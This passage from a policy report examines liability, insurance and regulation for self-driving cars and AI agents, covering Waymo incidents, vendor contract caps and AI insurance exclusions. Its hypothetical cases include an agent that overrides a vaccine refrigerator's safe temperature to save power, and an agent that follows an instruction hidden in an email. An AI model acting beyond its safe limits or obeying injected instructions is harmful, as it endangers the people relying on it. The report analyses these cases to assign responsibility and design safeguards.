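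The main federal tool is a reporting order that NHTSA issued in 2021 and has since revised. It requires companies to report certain crashes, such as those that send someone to the hospital, if the automated system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out a crash just because the system switched off at the last moment. But the company writes the report itself, as the Cruise case showed.

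The State Assembly's paper counts 927 reported crashes in the 12 months before June 2026. Since 2021, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. These figures don't show who was to blame, because the order covers any crash involving a self-driving car. In one crash reported in July 2026, a human driver making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo (report reproduced in The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). Later that month in Los Angeles, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo (The Machine Record, *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*).

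A crash in August is harder to classify. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. This crash began like the one in San Francisco. Whether the Waymo contributed to the death would depend on its speed and on what it did after the impact, and its sensor data may be the only evidence of either.

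### Four hard cases

#### The car hands over seconds before a crash

In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. According to the State Assembly's paper, a tiny rounding error caused the software to wrongly determine that it had lost track of its location. The driving system shut down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds.

Suppose the same fault occurs at 70 miles per hour with a person in the driver's seat. The car travels about 78 metres in 2.5 seconds, but Britain's Highway Code gives a typical stopping distance of 96 metres for an alert driver, so even a perfect reaction would come too late. Under Britain's 2024 Act, a user-in-charge stays immune from prosecution until a set transition period ends, and the car must be able to cope safely if the person does not respond. The injured person is also protected, because the same insurance policy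 covers the car whether the software or the human is driving, and the 2018 Act applies even if the self-driving car only partly caused the accident.

California's rules are less clear on this point. State law requires cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision that occurs "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". Read literally, this might not cover a car whose system had switched off two seconds before the collision. The federal reporting order would cover the crash, but a company's report would not replace the sensor data.

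#### A remote assistant gives bad advice from abroad

Robotaxis sometimes get remote help from humans. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 assistants on duty at any time, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. The company says that the assistants advise the car but do not steer it, and that only a team in the United States can move a stopped vehicle.

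For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance for their self-driving cars. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Only Waymo had assistants overseas. They make up half its remote workforce and need only a driving licence from the country where they work. California's DMV has confirmed that it accepts foreign licences. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an assistant abroad, compared with 150 within the United States. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 miles per hour, which makes delay more dangerous.

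An assistant in the United States made the best-documented mistake. In January 2026 a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, and sent a query about whether the bus had its signals on. According to the NTSB, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers there did no better. The incident undermines the companies' assurance that their cars will ignore dangerous advice, but it gives little support to the idea that moving the jobs to America would solve the problem.

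If a child had been hit, the family could have sued Waymo over the assistant's carelessness as well as the car's design. An employer is vicariously liable for its staff wherever they work, though the claim is harder to make if a contractor employs them. Prosecuting an assistant in Manila would be much harder than prosecuting Vasquez. Britain's licensed operator and Germany's keeper are better answers because courts can reach the responsible party even if they can't reach its workers. Markey has announced a bill to set federal standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and acceptable delays.

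#### An update fails

A software fault can affect every car in a fleet, whereas a bad human driver is only one driver. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and updated its software after Texas officials reported at least 19 cases that school year of its cars unlawfully driving past stopped school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that more incidents followed in January.

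NHTSA clearly had the authority to recall the software, but the recall was an inadequate remedy. A recall works well for a faulty bolt because an inspector can confirm that the new one holds, but a software fix for a rare situation has to be tested in many versions of that situation, and the company that wrote the fix did most of the testing. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, during which the software may change many times.

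A software update that led to an injury would also test Britain's system. The insurer would pay the victim and try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. If an update made the car dangerous after that, the insurer might have to prove negligence instead. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids this difficulty by keeping manufacturers responsible for updates under their control.

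#### The maker goes bankrupt

In Britain and Germany, the victim of a bankrupt manufacturer's car would still be paid, because the claim is against the vehicle's insurer, which would bear the loss. In California, a robotaxi company may be the maker, owner and operator, so a single bankruptcy would remove all three possible defendants. State law requires $5 million of insurance or equivalent security, which is far more than most motorists carry but less than the lowest reported estimate of the Cruise settlement. A faulty update could also injure many people in one day.

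Bankruptcy also leaves nobody to maintain the software. When the electric-car maker Fisker collapsed in 2024, its customers formed an association to keep their cars' software and repairs going. Volunteers could hardly do the same for a driving system. Britain can check a company's finances before authorising its vehicles, and suspend the authorisation if the company fails. After a suspension, owners could still drive manually if their cars have steering wheels.

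### Which rules held in 2026

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once waited 53 minutes on hold. According to the State Assembly's paper, the mayor eventually telephoned Waymo's chief executive. No category of crash covered this, because a car that blocks a fire engine may never touch it. The DMV had been learning of such incidents from the news and social media. Companies in California now have to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, clear their fleets from an emergency area on request and report cars that get stuck.

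A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 turned out better than the one in San Francisco. The NTSB found that a Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked, hit a student and stopped almost immediately. An assistant called emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, and the student had only minor injuries.

California used its power to restrict a company's operations against Waymo in November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Three of them had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a driver on Highway 280 filmed a Waymo trying to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The DMV said that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo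 responded that nobody had been hurt near the construction site and that no collision had occurred. The company must show that its cars can handle construction zones before they can return to the freeways.

The DMV acted before an injury and without deciding whether an engineer, an assistant or the software was to blame. It could also leave the cars running on city streets, which revoking the whole permit would have prevented. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company then stopped freeway driving across the country, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's order had no legal force.

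## What do contracts and insurance policies leave uncovered?

Waymo develops its driving system and runs the cars that use it, so an injured person knows which company to pursue. But most businesses rent their AI agents from one company and buy insurance from several others. After an accident, the supply contract and the insurance policies determine how these companies divide the loss, and the people who draft each document often assume that another one covers whatever theirs leaves out.

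Suppose a clinic pays a software company (the vendor) $60,000 a year for an agent that books appointments, orders stock and keeps the electricity bill down. One hot Friday the price of power rises, so the agent raises the vaccine refrigerator's temperature from 5°C to 14°C for the weekend. Most refrigerated vaccines must stay between 2°C and 8°C, and a spoiled dose may look the same as a good one. The nurses use the vaccines for six weeks before anyone checks the temperature log. The clinic has to throw away the remaining stock and vaccinate 4,000 people again. By then, some of them have caught diseases they thought they were protected against.

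### How a supply contract moves the risk

A *warranty* is a promise about how a product will perform, and a supplier that breaks it may owe damages. Suppliers of AI agents typically offer software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, reliability and fitness for purpose, according to *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for customers by the law firm Clifford Chance. Many also tell customers not to rely on what the AI produces. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, which cover schools, say that factual statements "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". A teacher can do this before repeating a statement to a class, but the clinic's agent changed the temperature before staff could check the change.

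Other terms make customers responsible for what happens in their accounts. Anthropic tells users of its consumer services, "You are responsible for all activity under the account". This clause makes sense when someone shares a password, but it is also broad enough to cover what an agent does while the user is asleep. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* make a business "responsible for fees incurred by its account", so a customer whose agent gets stuck in a loop may have to pay for every repetition.

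Some clauses still use "agent" to mean a person or firm that acts for another. OpenAI's *Business terms* let a company share confidential information with "employees, contractors, and agents" who are bound to keep it secret, and make the company responsible if they don't. Software cannot owe anyone a duty of secrecy, so lawyers could dispute whether the clause covers an AI agent that emails a trade secret to the wrong person.

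A *liability cap* limits what one party can recover from the other, often to the fees the customer has paid. Clifford Chance notes that contracts also commonly exclude lost profits, lost data and "consequential" or "indirect" losses. These are the losses an agent is most likely to cause, for example by mispricing a product or deleting a database. OpenAI's *Merchant feed terms of service*, for businesses that send it product listings, cap its total liability at $1,000. Under the same terms, neither side is liable for indirect losses, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The cap protects only OpenAI and has no such exception, although it applies only as far as the law permits.

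An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss, usually when an outsider sues them. OpenAI's *Service terms* give Enterprise customers an indemnity against claims that the AI's output infringes intellectual property. That would help a clinic accused of copying a leaflet, but not one whose patients caught measles. Clifford Chance finds that standard indemnities do not typically cover what an agent does or fails to do. Indemnities can also protect the provider, as in the merchant terms, where the merchant indemnifies OpenAI.

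Finally, *acceptable-use terms* list what customers may not do with the service. They help prevent misuse, but they also give the vendor a defence. If the clinic's contract prohibited connecting the agent to safety-critical equipment, the vendor could argue that the clinic broke the contract first, and the clinic might not recover even its $60,000.

Suppliers have good reason to cap their liability, because one fault can harm many customers at once. If the vendor has 2,000 similar customers, it earns $120 million a year. A faulty update that cost each of them $3 million would cause $6 billion in losses, which no company of that size could pay. Capping each customer's claim at a year's fees would limit the vendor's total liability to $120 million. If the vendor accepted the full risk, it would have to charge far more, and many clinics would prefer the cheaper service. Clifford Chance advises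 customers who spend heavily to negotiate higher caps and broader indemnities, but says this may be impossible for off-the-shelf tools.

The patients never agreed to the contract, so its cap does not limit what they can claim from the vendor. In some countries the law also prevents a supplier from excluding liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to limit by contract what they owe an injured person. But to recover from the vendor, patients still have to show that it owed them a duty or sold a defective product. The cap also affects them indirectly, because the clinic has less money to pay them if it recovers less from the vendor.

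### Delta's claim against CrowdStrike

The best-known current test of a liability cap involves ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Like a company supplying AI agents, CrowdStrike could change thousands of customers' machines at once and had limited its liability to them by contract.

The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers. Delta estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million and its fuel savings at $50 million, for a net loss of $500 million. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at under $10 million. If the lawyer is right, Delta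 can recover less than 2% of its net loss.

Delta is trying to avoid the cap by proving *gross negligence*, which in Georgia means failing to take even slight care. Lawyers told TechTarget that gross negligence or wilful misconduct, if proved, would override the cap. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue its gross negligence claim, along with a computer trespass claim and a narrower version of its fraud claim. Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*.

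The cap would probably still apply to ordinary carelessness. That matters for AI agents because a vendor may test one sensibly and still be surprised by what it does. Delta can at least point to a simple test that it says CrowdStrike skipped. The clinic would need something similar, such as proof that the vendor knew the agent changed refrigerator settings and released it anyway.

The Georgia court has not yet decided whether the cap holds. In its report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that the parties were still exchanging evidence, almost two years after the outage.

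Passengers who sued CrowdStrike had never agreed to a cap, but they did worse. CrowdStrike (2025) announced that a federal court in Texas had dismissed their claims because federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. Congress wrote that rule to stop each state from regulating airlines differently, but here it protected a software company. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 20 May 2026.

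Insurance worked better for United Airlines, which suffered losses in the same outage. It had bought cyber cover from eight insurers, and United says that seven paid and one, Homesite, refused to pay its $5 million share (Insurance Business, *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim*, 2026). Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, and accuses the airline of seeking to recover twice for the same loss (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026). United's experience shows that insurers will pay for a large software failure when it resembles the events their policies describe, as a computer outage does. A refrigerator that runs at the wrong temperature without malfunctioning may not resemble those events.

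### Which policy covers which loss?

Businesses commonly buy some combination of five kinds of insurance policy, though the details vary. Thomas Bentz, a lawyer at Holland & Knight, asked whether general liability or cyber insurance should cover a bodily injury caused by AI, and said that some losses fit neither (Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*).

| Policy | What it usually covers | What it usually leaves out |
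|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to other people and damage to their property | Purely financial loss and, often, professional services |
| Property | Damage to the business's own buildings, equipment and stock, and sometimes the income lost as a result | Harm to anyone else |
| Cyber | Data breaches, extortion, computer outages and the cost of responding to them | Injury and physical damage |
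| Professional liability | Clients' losses from careless professional work | Work outside the profession and, except in medical policies, most injuries |
| Technology errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from faulty technology or services | Injury, and businesses that only use technology |

Gaps appear when one policy covers the type of loss an agent causes and another covers the way the agent caused it, but neither covers the combination. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber policies usually require a security breach or a similar event, whereas an agent can do serious damage without one. Some insurers have extended cyber cover to physical harm. AIG's CyberEdge Plus, for example, covers injury and property damage only when a cyberattack causes them. A clinic with that policy might be covered if a hacker warmed its refrigerator, but not if its own agent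 did.

Financial losses without physical damage can also go uncovered. In the surveyors' case, general liability insurance should cover the guest's carbon monoxide poisoning but not the café's lost trade, because nothing at the café was damaged. If a court did hold the surveyors liable to the café, their professional policy might pay. A shop that used the same kind of agent to manage its building would probably not have such a policy. The café could claim on its own insurance, but cover for lost income often requires damage to the insured premises, unless the owner has bought an extension that covers street closures.

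Some AI losses do fit existing policies. Daniel Woods of the insurer Coalition told Andrews that businesses with errors and omissions cover may be able to claim for some incorrect chatbot answers. Coalition also examined nearly 200 cyber claims from 2023 to 2025 and found that chatbots featured in 5% of the web privacy claims, mostly because visitors alleged that a site had recorded their chats without permission.

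Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for insurance agents, told Andrews that many insurers are "quietly treating" AI incidents as part of cyber, fraud, professional liability and errors and omissions risk. This is *silent cover*, because the policies don't explicitly include or exclude AI. It can benefit policyholders, because an insurer that forgot to exclude a risk may have to pay for it. But nobody can be sure a loss is covered until after it happens, when the insurer has the strongest reason to dispute the claim.

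### How silent cyber cover ended

Insurers learned from NotPetya how expensive such arguments can be. The malware spread around the world from Ukrainian accounting software in June 2017. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no practical way to recover their files by paying. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and the White House estimated total damage at $10 billion.

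The drug company Merck lost the use of more than 40,000 computers and claimed about $1.4 billion from its property insurers. Its "all-risk" policies covered any cause of damage they did not exclude, and they expressly counted the corruption of data and software as damage. The policies did not mention state-backed hacking, but they did exclude "hostile or warlike action" by a government, and several insurers refused to pay on that ground.

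A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The judges accepted that a government might have been behind the malware, but held that the exclusion applied to military action, not to an attack on a company's accounting software. Insurers could have rewritten the clause, which had barely changed in decades, if they had wanted to exclude state-backed cyberattacks. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case and more than six years after the attack. A clinic with patients to revaccinate could not wait as long as Merck did.

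Without waiting for the courts, Lloyd's of London, a market in which many insurers share large risks, told its members in July 2019 that every policy must state clearly whether it covered cyber losses. The rule applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other kinds of insurance in stages after that. Britain's insurance regulator had been pressing insurers since 2017 to deal with silent cover, where a policy neither expressly includes nor excludes cyber losses.

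Insurers could comply by either covering or excluding cyber losses, and many excluded them. One standard London clause for property policies defines a cyber incident to include an error in operating a computer system. An insurer using that clause could refuse to replace the clinic's vaccines even though nobody had hacked anything. Starting in March 2023, Lloyd's required even cyber policies to exclude certain state-backed attacks. Clear wording helped businesses understand what their policies covered and encouraged many to buy separate cyber insurance, but it also left some losses uninsured.

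### Exclusions for AI, and policies that cover it

Insurers have started writing exclusions for AI before suffering an AI loss on the scale of NotPetya. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes coverage for injury, property damage and what insurers call "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation, from a general liability policy. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to policies that cover a company's products and finished work.

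The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, such as text, images or code. The clinic's agent runs on a language model, so it almost certainly qualifies. The clinic's lawyers could still argue that the patients' illnesses arose from a warm refrigerator and not from generated content, but American courts often read "arising out of" broadly. If the clinic had used a program that set temperatures by a fixed formula, the exclusion would not have applied, and the same mistake could have been covered.

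Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley drafted one for management and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use, development or deployment of AI, generative or not. By late 2025, AIG and Great American had also asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them. Because the exclusions are optional, neighbouring clinics may have different cover, and a clinic whose policy has no AI exclusion still has to rely on silent cover.

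Insurers can usually absorb one very large claim. They worry more about thousands of claims arriving together because many businesses use the same model. The vendor's cap addresses the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhu adds that insurers have little claims history and that agents change too quickly for old claims to predict new ones. These are fair reasons to set premiums carefully and limit total exposure, but weaker reasons for a complete exclusion, since insurers also sold cyber cover before they had much data.

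Several companies now sell policies that expressly cover AI. The descriptions below come from Zhu, who notes that the policies' full text is often not public.

| Policy | What makes the insurer pay | Would it help the clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| AXA XL's generative AI extension to cyber cover | Poisoned training data, infringement claims or certain breaches of the EU's AI Act | No; it is meant for companies that develop their own models |
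| Vouch's AI extension to errors and omissions cover | Claims over bias, intellectual property, false answers and other algorithmic errors | Probably not; it suits companies that sell AI services |
| Armilla's separate AI liability policy | Damage from an AI system's errors or poor performance, without a breach | Perhaps, if the wording includes injury |
| Mosaic's aiSure, backed by Munich Re | Measured performance falling below an agreed level | Probably not |
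| HSB's AI liability policy for small businesses | Lawsuits over the use of AI, including for injury | Yes, up to its limit |

The aiSure policy pays out quickly because nobody has to prove negligence, but the agreed measurement may miss the harm. If the clinic and the insurer had agreed to measure electricity savings, the agent would have exceeded its target on the weekend it spoiled the vaccines. HSB's policy is closest to what the clinic needs, but it may not be available everywhere because it is sold through other insurers and depends on regulators' approval.

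Good pricing could also prevent some accidents. Zhu argues that premiums should depend more on what a business's agent has permission to do than on the business's revenue. An agent that suggests a refrigerator setting is much less dangerous than one that changes it, even if both use the same model. If the insurer charged the clinic more for an agent that can change the setting, the manager would have a reason to keep a person in charge of the thermostat.

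### Zhu's proposal for mixed causes

Buying several policies creates another problem when a loss has several causes, because each insurer can plausibly argue that another should pay first. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in an email to the clinic, the agent follows it and warms the refrigerator, and the vendor had not switched on an approval step it had promised. The clinic's cyber insurer might blame the agent's error, its AI insurer might blame the attacker, and the vendor's insurer might blame both.

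Zhu proposes that insurers agree on the division before a loss. The main parts would work as follows:

1. The policy lists the AI systems it covers, the tools they can use and the changes they have permission to make.
2. AI losses have their own annual limit, so that they do not use up the money available for ordinary cyber claims.
3. If cyber, technology services and AI behaviour all contribute to a loss, the insurers divide it by "proximate harm category", meaning the kind of harm that resulted.
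4. The policyholder keeps records of the agent's instructions, actions and approvals where they are reasonably available.

In the clinic's case, the cyber insurer would pay to investigate the email, while the injury claims would go to a policy that covers injury. It makes sense to divide a loss by the kind of harm because an insurer can tell an illness from a data breach much more easily than it can decide how much an email, an agent and a missing approval step each contributed. Chaucer and Armilla already sell a coordinated arrangement, Vanguard AI, with a separate limit for AI and rules agreed in advance.

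Zhu's clause needs more detail before insurers could rely on it. It sorts losses by harm, but the claims process in the same paper starts by identifying the primary cause. If the insurers decided the email was the primary cause, the patients' claims would go to the cyber insurer, whose policy may exclude injury. Zhu acknowledges that the formula must be clear enough for claims staff and for reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. It also has to appear in every policy involved, since an insurer is not bound by a division it never agreed to.

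The record-keeping condition could hurt the people the insurance is supposed to compensate. Clifford Chance warns that customers may have no contractual right to see an agent's logs, so the clinic might be unable to produce records that only its vendor holds. The words "where reasonably available" should protect the clinic in that case. But if it carelessly deleted its own records, the insurer might refuse to pay, and patients would suffer for a mistake they could not have prevented. British law on self-driving cars avoids this by making the insurer pay injured strangers first and recover from the owner later.

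An agreement to divide a loss also cannot create cover that nobody has bought. If every policy excludes injuries caused by AI, Zhu's clause assigns the patients' claims to a category that no policy covers. Zhu therefore suggests an optional *buy-back*, in which the policyholder pays extra to restore cover for injury and property damage from listed AI systems, up to a separate limit.

### Who pays for the warm vaccines?

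Return to the simpler accident, in which the agent warmed the refrigerator to save power and no attacker was involved. The losses come to $3 million:

- $200,000 for the spoiled stock;
- $800,000 to vaccinate 4,000 people again, at $200 each;
- $2 million for 20 patients who became ill, at an average of $100,000 each.

Assume that the clinic is liable for all of it, and that the patients cannot win a direct claim against the vendor because they cannot prove the vendor was careless and the court does not treat rented software as a product.

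| Who might pay | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Property insurer | $200,000 | It covers the clinic's stock, but not harm to patients |
| Vendor | $60,000 | The contract caps its liability at a year's fees |
| General liability insurer | $0 | The policy has the broadest exclusion for generative AI |
| Malpractice insurer | $0 | It added an AI exclusion when the clinic last renewed |
| Cyber insurer | $0 | There was no breach, and the policy excludes injury |
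| The clinic | $1,000,000 | It has no more money |
| **Total** | **$1,260,000** | |

The patients bear the remaining $1.74 million. If the clinic spends $800,000 on new vaccinations first, which is the sensible choice for public health, it has $260,000 left for the 20 people who became ill, or 13 cents for every dollar they lost. The vendor may have several million dollars of technology errors and omissions insurance, but that insurance covers only what the vendor owes, which is $60,000.

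Changing one term at a time shows which ones matter to the patients.

| Changed term | Left with the patients |
|---|---|
| None | $1.74 million |
| The vendor doubles its cap to $120,000 | $1.68 million |
| The vendor raises its cap to ten years' fees, or $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| The clinic buys back injury cover for its agent, with a limit of $1 million | $740,000 |
| The clinic buys back injury cover with a limit of $2 million | Nothing |
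| The property insurer excludes computer errors, and the clinic replaces the stock itself | $1.94 million |

Doubling the cap would be a success for the clinic's negotiator, but it would reduce the patients' loss by only about 3%. To remove that loss entirely, the vendor would have to accept a cap of $1.8 million, 30 times its annual fee, and drop any exclusion for indirect losses. That would expose the vendor to the risk it set a low cap to avoid, which is one bad update going out to 2,000 customers.

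The injury buy-back is the more realistic change. With a limit of $2 million, the insurer pays the people who became ill, the vendor pays its $60,000, and the clinic can pay the remaining $740,000 for new vaccinations and stay open. The insurer would face the same danger from a shared fault, but it can limit how many of the vendor's customers it covers and buy reinsurance. Zhu recommends making such cover conditional on safety requirements. In this case, the insurer could require a refrigerator that rejects any setting above 8°C, which would have prevented the accident whatever the agent decided.

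## How can regulators make sure that every risk has an owner?

An insurer can require only the clinics that buy its policy to use a refrigerator that rejects dangerous settings. A regulator can require this everywhere, provided that some regulator considers the agent its responsibility. Governments have tried to settle in advance which regulator is responsible by sorting AI systems into categories, appointing someone to decide doubtful cases, and imposing a general duty that covers whatever the specific laws miss. They can also make one company responsible for each system. None of these measures works for long unless somebody finds out what went wrong, so someone must also be responsible for investigating.

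### Sorting by intended purpose

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for *high-risk* systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, keep logs and design for human oversight. A system can qualify if it is a safety component of a product that other EU laws regulate, such as a lift, or is such a product itself. It can also qualify if its supplier intends it for use in one of eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and critical infrastructure.

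This works for a program that scores job applicants, because its purpose is clear before the sale and stays the same afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it works badly for agents, because their risks depend on the tools and permissions that users give them. The clinic's vendor sold an office assistant, which became dangerous when someone connected it to the vaccine refrigerator, a use outside the eight areas.

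Even a fixed use can be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a 2023 study, done while the Act was a draft, in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. Their own example is an agent that trains a company's staff on the job, which might or might not count as part of a vocational training institution.

Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system, such as a general agent, counts as high-risk unless its supplier excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer in the terms of service alone does not exempt the supplier from the high-risk duties if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. The guidelines would not add any areas to the Act's list of high-risk areas, but they would make the Act harder to avoid than the rules on medical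 devices, which give more weight to how a maker describes its chatbot.

A customer who uses an agent for a high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider and takes on the provider's duties. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which require the original supplier to help such a customer with documents, known failure modes and access for testing. The supplier is exempt if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use, and any well-advised supplier will include this statement in its contracts. The customer is then legally responsible for the risk but cannot examine the model that creates it, so this arrangement fails the test of whether the responsible party can do the job.

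Some companies have no role under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the firms supplying an agent's tools, such as a payment service or a booking system, are usually neither model providers nor system providers. The Act leaves their cooperation mostly to contracts.

Enforcement is also divided between national authorities, which supervise high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office takes over the whole case when one company makes both the model and the system. If a small firm builds an agent on someone else's model, both authorities may have reason to act, and each may wait for the other. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025. It offers senior technical specialists $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute.

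The high-risk duties have not yet been tested in practice. Those for the eight sensitive areas were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because the technical standards were late. The duties for regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028.

### Sorting by what an agent is allowed to do

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents, modelled on those for self-driving cars. An agent's level depends on how general its tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how it acts, and which outside tools it can access. At Levels 1 and 2, the user supervises closely and remains largely liable. At Levels 3 and 4, responsibility starts to move to developers, who bear most of it at Level 5, where users have little control.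 Interface intends the levels to help courts decide how much care to expect from each side, and to encourage developers to build logs, approval steps and emergency overrides.

Unlike the AI Act's list of purposes, this scale measures what changed when the surveyors replaced a clerk with an agent. But an agent, unlike a car, can operate at several levels on the same day. The surveyors' agent might ask permission before ordering a boiler but cancel an engineer's visit without asking. Autonomy is also a poor measure of danger, since an agent that proposes drug doses for a tired nurse to approve is more dangerous than one that writes birthday poems unsupervised.

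Developers could also easily manipulate the levels. If liability moves to the developer when users lose control, a developer can add an "approve" button that the user will press 300 times a day without reading what they are approving. The agent stays at a low level and the user stays liable, as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The scale also does not establish which of the surveyors' two suppliers should be liable, because Interface groups everyone on the supply side as "the developer".

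Regulators might do better to set rules for each action that software is permitted to take. A regulator could let the surveyors' agent reschedule visits to change light bulbs, but require a second check before any software cancels a gas visit. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the country's digital regulator published in January 2026, similarly advises organisations to limit what each agent can access, decide when a human must approve an action, and keep named people accountable. Because the framework is voluntary, it gives a risk an owner only if the organisation already wants one.

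### An office that has to decide

Every classification leaves borderline cases, and the FDA has had an office for them since 2002. Its Office of Combination Products deals with products that mix a drug, a device or a biological product, each of which has its own centre within the agency. A maker who is unsure where a product belongs can get a binding answer:

1. The maker describes the product in no more than 15 pages and recommends a centre.
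2. The office identifies the product's *primary mode of action*, meaning the one that contributes most to its intended effect on the patient. A drug-coated stent goes to the device centre because its main job is to hold an artery open. A wafer that releases chemotherapy in the brain goes to the drug centre.
3. If the office cannot tell which action is primary, it chooses the centre that handles products with similar safety questions or, if there is none, the centre with the most relevant expertise.
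4. The office has 60 days. If it misses the deadline, the maker's recommendation takes effect.

The default answer in the last step is especially clever because it stops the agency from avoiding a decision by waiting. The FDA's annual reports show that it generally meets the deadline. Its classifications can still be wrong, and some are challenged in court. In a 2021 case about a barium liquid that makes organs visible on X-rays, a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not regulate a product as a drug if it met the legal definition of a device.

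Regulators could not apply the test to AI agents unchanged. The clinic's agent mainly booked appointments, so assigning it by primary mode of action would put it under whoever oversees booking software. The fallback in the third step suits agents better because it is based on the most serious safety questions rather than the main benefit.

The office's reach is also narrow. It moves products between centres of one agency and acts when a maker asks, but a company that sells its chatbot as a general assistant has no reason to ask. A version for AI would have to work across agencies and accept referrals from patients, hospitals and other regulators. It would also need a different default, because adopting the company's preferred answer would reward vague applications. One possibility is that the agency that receives a complaint keeps it until another formally accepts it. In the drug case, the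 device regulator would then have had to investigate the chatbot or find another agency that would. This rule would remove the main reason for agencies to hold back in Buzbee's regulatory commons, which is that they can wait without consequences.

Britain has relied on cooperation instead. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive governments told existing regulators to oversee AI within their own sectors. In its 2021 strategy, the government admitted that this could lead to contradictory approaches and overlapping mandates. Four regulators had already formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020 to share practices and avoid duplication. They cover communications, competition, data protection and finance, so neither the medical device regulator nor the workplace safety regulator is a member. The forum can help regulators that want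 to act, but it has no power to order a member to take a case that none of them wants.

### A duty that covers whatever is left

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products. It applies to products that no specific law covers, and to any risks that a product's specific laws leave out. A toy robot might meet every rule on toys and still break this regulation if its software tells a child to climb out of a window.

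The regulation covers AI fairly well. When authorities judge whether a product is safe, they must consider its cybersecurity, its effect on other products and any ability to learn. The regulation's preamble also mentions risks to mental health. Each product must have a business in the EU that is responsible for it, and a manufacturer that learns of a serious accident must report it without undue delay. The AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a "safety net" for AI products that are not high-risk.

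Still, the regulation would not cover most of the cases above. It applies only to products that consumers use or are likely to use, and the clinic, the surveyors and the water utility all bought their agents for business. It concerns health and safety, so the café could not rely on it. It also covers only "items", which plainly include the patient's pill dispenser but may not include the chatbot, because lawyers disagree about whether software sold without hardware counts.

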